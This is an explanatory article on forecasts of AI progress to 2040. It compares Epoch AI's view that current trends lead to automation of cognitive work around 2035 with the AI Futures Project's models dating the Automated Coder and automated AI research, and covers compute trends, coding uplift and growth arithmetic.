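# Forecasts of AI Progress to 2040: Coding Automation, Economic Growth and the Widening Uncertainty after 2035

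## What is being forecast, and how the forecasts are stated

Forecasts of AI progress to 2040 estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will automate software work, when it will automate all cognitive work (work done with the mind rather than the hands), and how much faster the economy will grow as a result. Growth here means growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. The forecasters work at small research organisations that track AI, at universities and central banks, and at AI companies. Their dates for automating cognitive work range from before 2030 to the middle of the century or later, and their growth rates range from about 2% a year to 30% or more.

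Part of that spread arises because many forecasts predict "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement to this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND. For example, one forecaster may mean the date when a system could do the work, while another means the date when firms are using it. The review notes that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree substantially.

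### The ladder of milestones

The least demanding milestone is writing code. In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla, director of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, came to regard it as plausible that AI would write all code by 2030. Neither concluded that software engineers would be out of a job by then. A company that no longer paid people to write code could still need engineers to work out what a product should do, choose a structure that others can maintain, decide what to test and talk to other teams. Many senior engineers already spend little of their day programming.

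Replacing the whole coding staff is a more demanding milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an Automated Coder (AC) as AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition doesn't require any actual layoffs. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a numerical model of AI development, uses a stricter version, in which an AC placed in a present-day AI company and given 5% of its computing power would do as much coding on its own as the company's human coders would do without AI.

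An AI that automates coding still has to be told what to build. To decide that itself, it needs what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all AI research without human researchers. In the 2025 model, an SAR must be an Automated Coder and must also have the research taste of a team in which every member is as good as the best one.

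Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, including work done outside AI companies. In the model, a system meets this standard if it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, its lead over the best human must be twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional.

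Physical labour is a separate case because automating it requires robots as well as software. Epoch AI estimates that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on remote-only tasks, which a person can do entirely through a computer. An AI that matched every expert at computer work still could not do most of the remaining 70% without robots.

The date of one milestone does not determine the date of the next. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats software engineering and research taste as a single skill, so it gives a date for the automation of AI research but none for what comes after. The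 gap between machines being able to do all human work and actually replacing workers can be longer still. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of the question shifts such answers by 10 to 15 years even under one definition, so neither date is precise to the year.

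Forecasters who agree about test scores can still disagree about when milestones will be reached. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare models, as a sign of progress towards AI that can do everything.

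### Modes, medians, intervals and conditions

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. The modal forecast is the single most likely outcome or date. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance. In a symmetrical distribution the two coincide, but forecasts of AI milestones usually have a long late tail, since a milestone cannot arrive in the past and can take many decades. An invented example shows the effect:

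| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| 2030 | 10% | 15% |
| 2031 | 15% | 30% |
| 2032 | 10% | 40% |
| 2033 | 6% | 46% |
| 2034 | 4% | 50% |
| 2035–2039 | 15% | 65% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 90% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is 2031. The median is about three and a half years later, because the cumulative probability reaches 50% only at the end of 2034. If the forecaster halves the chances for 2033 and 2034 and moves those five percentage points to the 2040s and 2050s, the mode stays at 2031 but the median moves to 2036.

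An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. In the example, it runs from the middle of 2030 to the end of 2059. A 90% interval is wider, leaving out only 5% at each end. One of the two Epoch AI speakers gave 2035 as the date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a human, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. The other gave 2034 as the mode and thought the median might be a decade later. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder was more lopsided, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this shape arises partly because computing power and research staff are projected to grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the slower scenarios over more years.

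Confusing a forecaster's median with their mode, the single most likely year, can suggest a change of mind that never happened. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, has AI overtaking human researchers in 2027. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that this date matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication the median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only the mode. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) names four newspapers that later compared the old mode with newer median-based figures. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had moved later, to December 2030, but the comparison made the shift look about a year longer than it was.

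Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning they give the chance of an outcome assuming that something else holds. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The group admits that it had been unclear about this, and that some members had been assuming no slowdown while its published notes implied that the dates allowed for one. The condition can change a probability considerably. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster there, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Someone who accepted that figure, but saw a 25% chance of a slowdown severe enough to rule the date out, should put the unconditional probability at 45%. Sevilla and Edelman likewise leave political reactions out of the course they consider most likely.

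### Compute and time horizons

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. It depends on how many chips the developer runs, how fast they are and how long the training lasts. Sevilla and Edelman expect the largest training run to reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a thousand times as much as the runs of 2025. By comparison, they estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train as its earlier model GPT-2.

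Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the operations, and the developer also triples the number of operations, effective compute rises ninefold. Applying this definition requires a way to judge when two models have the same ability. By default, the AI Futures Project displays the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, which combines many benchmarks. The project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 it put the current level at 161 points and the pace at 15 points a year. It also concedes that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability looks increasingly doubtful.

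A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR tests models on tasks that people have already been timed doing. Models mostly succeed at the short tasks and mostly fail at the long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the length at which success drops to 50%. An 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the horizon measures human working time, not the AI's.

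Deciding which horizon a milestone requires is harder. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Lifland's figure in the original model was about 125 years. METR suspects that the concept is too loosely defined to support such a forecast. It notes that changing one setting in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work, where 1 means no speed-up.

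### The arithmetic of growth

Because growth compounds, output that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 35 years at 2%, 7.3 years at 10% and 2.6 years at 30%. Over a decade, an economy that starts at 100 reaches about 122 at 2% growth, 259 at 10% and 1,379 at 30%.

The lowest of these is familiar, since modern economies, including the United States, have grown by around 2% a year for some 70 years, by Sevilla and Edelman's rough figure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, puts the typical baseline forecast of government agencies and private forecasters for the United States at 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. At 1.7%, an economy doubles in about 41 years.

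The Epoch AI speakers define explosive growth as an average of at least 30% a year for at least five years in a row, enough to multiply output by about 3.7. Other writers use the phrase more loosely for any growth far above the historical trend.

Economists often state the effect of AI in units that are easy to mistake for the growth rate of GDP. One is the level of GDP. Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% in total by 2035, not 1.5% a year. Another is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Its growth is the usual measure of technical progress. Adding 0.5 percentage points to yearly total factor productivity growth would raise an economy's growth rate from 2% to roughly 2.5%, before counting any extra investment that followed.

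### The main views

Most rows of the table below have gaps, marked with a dash, because forecasters of AI ability seldom give growth rates and economists seldom give dates for automation. The dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland are medians from April 2026. The AI Futures Project reported then that their TED-AI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier. Their January medians were December 2030 and January 2035, so the April medians are roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. The group said in its August update that its dates were slightly earlier again.

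Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public about economic growth in 2030 and 2050, but not in the years between. They also summarise two widely differing positions. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100, provided that somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

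| Who | Automated coding | All cognitive work | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Edelman, Epoch AI (most likely course) | AI writes all code by about 2030 | 2034–35 | About 10% by 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (median) | AC in mid-2028 | TED-AI in about mid-2029 | – |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project (median) | AC in mid-2030 | TED-AI in about mid-2033 | – |
| METR | 99% of AI research and development in about 2032 | – | – |
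| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, in Sarma and colleagues (median) | – | 2047; all labour in 2116 | – |
| Five groups surveyed by Karger and colleagues (median) | – | – | 2.5%; 3.5–4% among experts if AI progress is rapid |
| Acemoglu, in Karger and colleagues | – | – | Close to the baseline |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, in Karger and colleagues | – | – | Explosive by 2100 at roughly even odds, if AI can broadly replace labour |

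## The view that current trends lead to full automation of cognitive work around 2035

Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman built their forecast from quantities that Epoch AI already tracks, mainly training compute, investment and revenue. They extended each trend to see what it implied about work and growth. They discussed the forecast in "Forecasting AI progress until 2040", an episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* published on 4 September 2025. They probably recorded it that summer, since they mention that xAI's Grok 4, a July release, was already out. They present the forecast as their own, and Sevilla hesitated to call it Epoch's model because he wasn't sure that their colleagues would agree with it.

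In its strongest form, the view requires neither a scientific breakthrough nor AI that improves itself. Until about 2030, companies keep training larger models because each generation earns enough to justify the next. By about 2035, AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and the economy grows by 10% a year. Companies then build robots in very large numbers. Sevilla and Edelman stop forecasting around 2040. Anyone who finds this absurd has to say which trend will stop, and when. Edelman closed by saying that even a future in which the trends merely continue is "completely wild".

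### Compute and coding to 2030

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Edelman expected growth to fall to between 2.5 and 3 times a year, because some of it had come from training each model for longer. A run that starts later, with better chips and algorithms, can overtake one that lasts much more than three to six months, and the longer run also delays the work of turning the model into a product. Epoch AI attributes roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Growth compounds, so removing that third from fivefold growth leaves 5^(2/3), or about 2.9 times a year, which is within Edelman's range.

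Even with that slowdown, Sevilla and Edelman still forecast that the largest training run will reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is about 200 times the largest run known to Epoch AI, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, though they loosely describe it as a thousandfold increase. A thousandfold increase in five years would require compute to grow 4 times a year, well above Edelman's range, while a 200-fold increase would require 2.9 times a year. At 2.5 times a year, the largest run of 2030 would be about half the size they forecast.

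An estimate based on hardware is consistent with this. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the raw computing power of the leading training systems was on course to grow about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. The 2026 system, in Abilene, Texas, would be large enough for a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth of 2.2-fold a year from that point would be enough to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives the same figure. The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform that many operations. The hardware would cost about $200 billion and draw gigawatts of electricity, but the report finds no technical obstacle that would clearly rule this out by 2030.

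Training data could run short. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the available text, images, audio and video would support runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP, and the low end falls short of the target. Developers can make up some of a shortfall with model-generated data. The greater uncertainty is whether investors will keep believing that larger models will be profitable.

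To judge what a model of that size could do, Sevilla compared the increase with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was four tenfold steps. A thousandfold increase is three such steps, and a 200-fold increase is a little over two. On this basis, the two speakers expect the AI of 2030 to write all code, do routine computer tasks cheaply and reliably, and make discoveries in mathematics and physics, where people can check the answers. Sevilla thought AI would most likely have done the bulk of the work on one famous open problem by then, with mathematicians guiding it.

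Sevilla and Edelman disagreed about what engineers would do once AI wrote the code. Sevilla expected them to keep reviewing most of it, because companies worry about security and don't want software that only the AI understands. Edelman thought that review would become a formality, because engineers who keep reporting mistakes only to find that the AI was right will stop looking hard, and because a competitor that drops the reviews can charge less for a product that customers can't tell from the reviewed one.

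She expected people to take up each new ability within a year or two, possibly within months, since developers can add it to an app that people already use. Sevilla agreed that AI could help people adopt it, but he expected many of them to still have a human check the output. This disagreement matters for jobs and for how soon the ability raises economic growth, but it has little bearing on when AI will be able to write all code.

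Sevilla based his growth forecast for 2030, a rise from 2% to 4% a year, on AI companies' revenue. That revenue was tens of billions of dollars a year and tripling annually, but he assumed it would only double. Doubling annually from $20 billion in 2025 gives $640 billion in 2030, and the final year's increase of $320 billion is about 1% of US GDP. Sales would therefore supply only one of the two extra percentage points, even if customers cut no other spending to pay for AI. The other point would have to come from benefits to customers beyond the price they pay, or from building data centres and chip factories. Edelman thought this construction might raise GDP before the use of AI did.

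### The investment rule

Investors, Edelman argued, can't tell whether the right amount to spend on AI is billions of dollars or tens of trillions. To avoid a ruinous mistake, they assume that recent growth will last another year or two and invest for that. She expects yearly investment of about ten times AI revenue, so that revenue of $10 billion supports $100 billion of investment and revenue of $100 billion supports $1 trillion. She also expects each further tenfold build-out to take a year longer than the one before. This was her main disagreement with Epoch AI's economic model GATE, in which investors commit enormous sums at once. She described her own numbers as very approximate. Taken literally, her timing gives this schedule:

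| Tenfold build-out | Years it takes | Years since the start | Scale (start = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 100 | 3.2 times |
| Third | 3 | 6 | 1,000 | 2.2 times |
| Fourth | 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.8 times |
| Fifth | 5 | 15 | 100,000 | 1.6 times |

A thousandfold build-out starting in 2025 would be complete in 2031, close to the date in the forecast. But insufficient revenue could delay it. If revenue doubles every year from $20 billion in 2025, it will not pass $100 billion, the level that supports $1 trillion of investment, until 2028.

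Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), which Edelman wrote with Anson Ho, explains why larger projects take longer. A developer that needs less than $30 million of computing power can rent chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

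The essay applies this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion of compute in 2025 and was expanding it by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Edelman and Ho concede that the effect could be smaller, since builders sometimes finish faster than usual. For example, xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes about two years.

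Growth at the leading companies had not slowed by 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, far faster than the yearly doubling Sevilla had assumed. Part of the two companies' compute growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at about 2.5 times a year, slower than the growth in both companies' spending.

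### All cognitive work by 2035

Sevilla reached his estimate of 2034 by a method he called very crude. He expected a long tail of tasks to resist automation in 2030, including fine motor control, keeping track of a strategic situation and staying coherent over a long piece of work. He thought more compute would solve them, but that the increase could be smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, perhaps half as many orders of magnitude. That increase was four orders of magnitude, so he looked for a model with two more than the largest one in 2030, or 100 times its training compute, which is about 10³¹ FLOP. He guessed that developers would train such a model by 2034, even with slower construction. Edelman gave 2035 and said she had put about as much effort into her estimate as Sevilla had into his.

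The guess is hard to reconcile with her investment rule. A hundredfold increase in four years means growth of 3.2 times a year, faster than she expected even before 2030. Under the rule, the fourth and fifth tenfold build-outs take a combined nine years and finish in 2040. But the rule describes infrastructure, and training compute can grow faster for a time. A leading training run uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, so developers could devote a larger share to it. Chips also deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Unless these factors contribute substantially, 2034 is too early for the amount of compute Sevilla had in mind.

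Sevilla estimated growth using the rule of thumb that raising the growth rate by one percentage point in a given year requires automating another 1% of the tasks people do. If AI took over the remote-only 30% of American working time evenly across ten years, growth would rise by three points, from 2% to 5%. To reach 10%, AI would have to take over 8% of all tasks every year, and the remote-only ones would run out in less than four years. Sevilla claimed only that 10% growth could last for a few years, and thought going beyond it would require robots.

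Edelman doubted the rule of thumb because the share of tasks that AI must take over before growth responds could be much higher. She put more weight on research, where automated scientists could run far more experiments at once. Sevilla pictured a world in 2034 where ten years bring as much technical change as the thirty from 1995 to 2025, which he translated into growth of 6 to 10% a year.

### Robots, and the end of the forecast

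After 2035, the pace depends largely on physical work. Sevilla and Edelman suppose that companies begin building robots in earnest around then and have hundreds of millions of them, possibly billions, by about 2038. Robots that build more robots would remove the limit that human labour places on output. Growth would become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy expands. How quickly that happens depends on three things Sevilla and Edelman are unsure about: robot production, how much additional scientific labour achieves, and what AI far more intelligent than people could do.

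Edelman said the forecast "goes bananas" by 2040, and neither Edelman nor Sevilla would give a serious figure for AI's electricity use that year. Sevilla said that "our models break down", but his overall summary was still that AI could replace nearly all human labour by 2040.

### How likely they think it is

Edelman's 90% interval runs from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla considers 2034 the most likely single year for AI to become able to do all cognitive work, but his median may be as late as 2044 because he sees more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. He therefore thinks AI will more likely than not be unable to do all of it by 2035. If 10% economic growth depends on that automation, it is even less likely by then.

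Edelman and Sevilla said they pretty much agreed when they compared dates, but their views of the later years differ widely. If Edelman's interval ends in 2045, she gives a 5% chance that full automation arrives after that year, while Sevilla gives a chance close to 50%. Edelman said her median was probably closer to her mode than Sevilla's was to his.

Their method also makes the complete story improbable. Sevilla described it as repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 17% chance. They acknowledged that the exact sequence was very unlikely. Edelman was reassured that the result seemed too fast in some ways and too slow in others, since errors in opposite directions could partly cancel. Sevilla's later median implies that he thinks the errors don't cancel fully.

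The omission of politics from the speakers' most likely course is harder to defend as a forecast, because they thought a political response was very likely. Both expected AI to become a dominant election issue, probably by 2030, and unemployment to provoke a large government response. Edelman pointed to the trillions of dollars that the United States approved almost overnight during the Covid pandemic. She defended the exercise as a baseline that people need in order to know what they are intervening for or against.

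### Straight lines beyond the data

Extrapolation has a good record on compute. Epoch AI notes that the trend had held since 2010, and that extending it in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Over short periods, forecasters have more often underestimated AI's abilities than overestimated them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. His own trend projections for the end of 2026, published in March 2025, turned out too slow.

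Edelman herself said she sympathised with people who accuse forecasters of drawing a line through a few points and extending it wildly far. But she argued that the trends are real and that their consequences are large once someone works them out. This is a good defence of the compute projection to 2030 but a weaker one of the 2035 date, because nobody has measured a trend in the share of all cognitive work that AI can do.

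Training compute predicts even test scores imperfectly. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, differences in training compute explain about 45% of the variation in scores between models. Epoch AI's 2030 report states that scaling can't predict when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task. Benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and on some tasks larger models had not yet shown much improvement, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

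Without such a line, Sevilla can only guess that the remaining tasks need half the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the date is sensitive to that guess. If training compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year after 2030, the hundredfold increase he assumes arrives in about 2035. If the remaining tasks need a ten-thousandfold increase instead, the date moves to 2040, and if compute also grows by only a factor of 1.8 a year, it moves to about 2046.

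Sevilla predicted that economists would call a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 insane, and that people in AI would say the same of a forecast of only 10%. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) supports both predictions. The two economists consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they quote people in the AI industry who expect 30% or more. Moll and Imas's own baseline of 4 to 5% is close to what Sevilla expects as early as 2030.

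The slower dates also depend on Sevilla and Edelman's view that better algorithms come mainly from large experiments, so algorithmic progress slows when growth in compute does. Edelman said she was very uncertain about this. She expected that if AI research could progress without ever more computing power for experiments, automating it would lead to superintelligence almost immediately, and the ending of *AI 2027* would look basically correct.

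## The view that automated coding leads to automated AI research before 2030

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks that AI research could speed up enormously without an equal increase in computing power. Its forecasters accept that experiments need scarce chips. But a good researcher learns more from each experiment than a mediocre one, so an AI that chose experiments better than people do would make faster progress on the same chips. That progress would produce an AI with even better judgement. The forecasters think the most important date is when AI can do AI research, because AI that can do all other cognitive work might follow within a few years or even months.

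Their forecasts have become much earlier in less than a year. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. By November 2026, he and his co-authors all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

### From automated coding to self-improvement

The AI Futures Model follows a single leading AI company. It starts from projections of the company's computing power and research staff, and adds the work that AI does. Many of these quantities are uncertain, so the model is run many times with different values. The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a given year is the share of runs in which it does.

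The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder. How soon that happens depends on how much AI already speeds up the research and on how fast compute and staff grow. That growth could slow if investment, energy or chip production falls short. An Automated Coder can quickly write the code for any experiment, but the company still needs chips to run it. The supply of chips then limits the pace of research, and further improvements in coding matter less and less.

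From there, the company gains most by running better experiments, which takes research taste. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each estimated that the best researchers get roughly four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. An AI with the best researchers' taste would therefore get about four times as much out of the same chips as a median team. The AI Futures Project explained in December 2025 that the time from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automatic, how fast that taste improves, and how much the compute shortage limits the gains from coding. It estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures.

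In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Each advance makes the AI a better researcher, but the easiest ideas are found first, so the next advance takes more effort. If the AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even with no new chips. This is called a taste-only singularity. If the difficulty grows faster, the doublings slow down, and progress can stall until the company adds more compute.

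How quickly research accelerates depends heavily on whether each doubling of its speed takes less time than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, roughly the assumption behind *AI 2027*, then ten doublings take 19 months and make research about a thousand times as fast. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 13 years. In runs using Lifland's December 2025 estimates, the median ratio of each doubling time to the previous one was 1.2. The doublings got faster in 38% of runs, and in 17% of all runs they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

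Taste alone therefore doesn't produce an explosion in the model's median case. The real process is faster than the example because compute grows. The model gives a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder, which Lifland raised to 60% because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. A company with almost unlimited AI labour could also turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

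The August 2026 version made the fastest cases somewhat slower, since a better algorithm now has no effect until the company trains a new model with it. Halstead then capped the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his runs, to allow for AI that speeds up chip-making. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case some research steps have to happen one after another.

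### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive requires a measure of coding ability that can be tracked today, and the value of that measure at which a company could do without its human coders. The original model used METR's time horizon, but forecasters dispute both the horizon required and how fast horizons will grow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon.

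The August update added a method based on company revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extends that relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Tying revenue to ability instead of to the calendar lets the forecast reflect a slowdown in building data centres or a speed-up from AI research. With the index rising by 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold a year, but the project expects growth to slow and uses a median of five to seven times. Revenue is an indirect measure of ability because it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

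The other new method, coding uplift, is the preferred one. Kokotajlo wanted to use it in December 2025 but lacked the data. The uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon, and uplift follows an exponential trend more closely as effective compute grows. The forecast date therefore depends less on how sharply the trend curves upwards. The main disadvantage is that uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon.

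The full model takes as inputs today's uplift, its growth rate and an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. It then calculates how capable AI must be to do all coding tasks.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so the agreement made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already believed, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift method before he chose his inputs for it.

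### The uplift calculation

The simple version needs three numbers. Since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up, the part that grows is uplift minus 1, and the time to the Automated Coder is

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one number at a time, counting from mid-August 2026:

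| Uplift today | Doubling time (months) | Uplift at AC | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 20 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

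The higher threshold of 32 is the full model's median. An uplift of 4 is the average Anthropic's employees reported in an April 2026 survey, and 1.04 is about the lowest value Kokotajlo considers possible. Even varying today's uplift across this range moves the date by less than three years, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low starting point. However, errors can combine, and an uplift of 1.2 with a doubling time of eight months gives a date around the start of 2031.

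The doubling time is the most doubtful figure. In the Anthropic surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The later survey concerned an unusually strong model, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The two surveys also aren't fully comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

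His final median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, half a year earlier than the simple calculation gave. In the full model, AI's help with research speeds up the growth of effective compute, and uplift doubles faster as the Automated Coder approaches. The model assumes that the share of coding tasks that require people will eventually fall to zero.

### How the medians moved

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
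|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

The superhuman coder, the milestone in the *AI 2027* model, is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. With Lifland's median inputs and a trend that curves upwards, the old model put it in January 2027 and the new model puts it in December 2031. The modellers attribute about two of those five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automatic. The old model left out diminishing returns, so permanently doubling research effort permanently doubled the rate of progress. It also had a bug that exaggerated the help from partial automation. Changes to the inputs, mainly those for the horizon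 trend, account for about another year. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about one year, and including the computing power that experiments need adds another.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025, mainly because it had corrected its model, and then earlier the following April because of new data. METR had revised its set of tasks, and newly released models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The project also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. It gave a little weight to some AI company researchers' repeated predictions that AI research would soon be automated.

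In August the three dating methods agreed closely enough that Kokotajlo largely adopted the model's date. He moved it one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, which suggested mid-2027. Lifland's date moved by less because he still set it later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data.

The medians leave out large differences in the tails. These are the August forecasts for the Automated Coder, as Lifland and colleagues published them:

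| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

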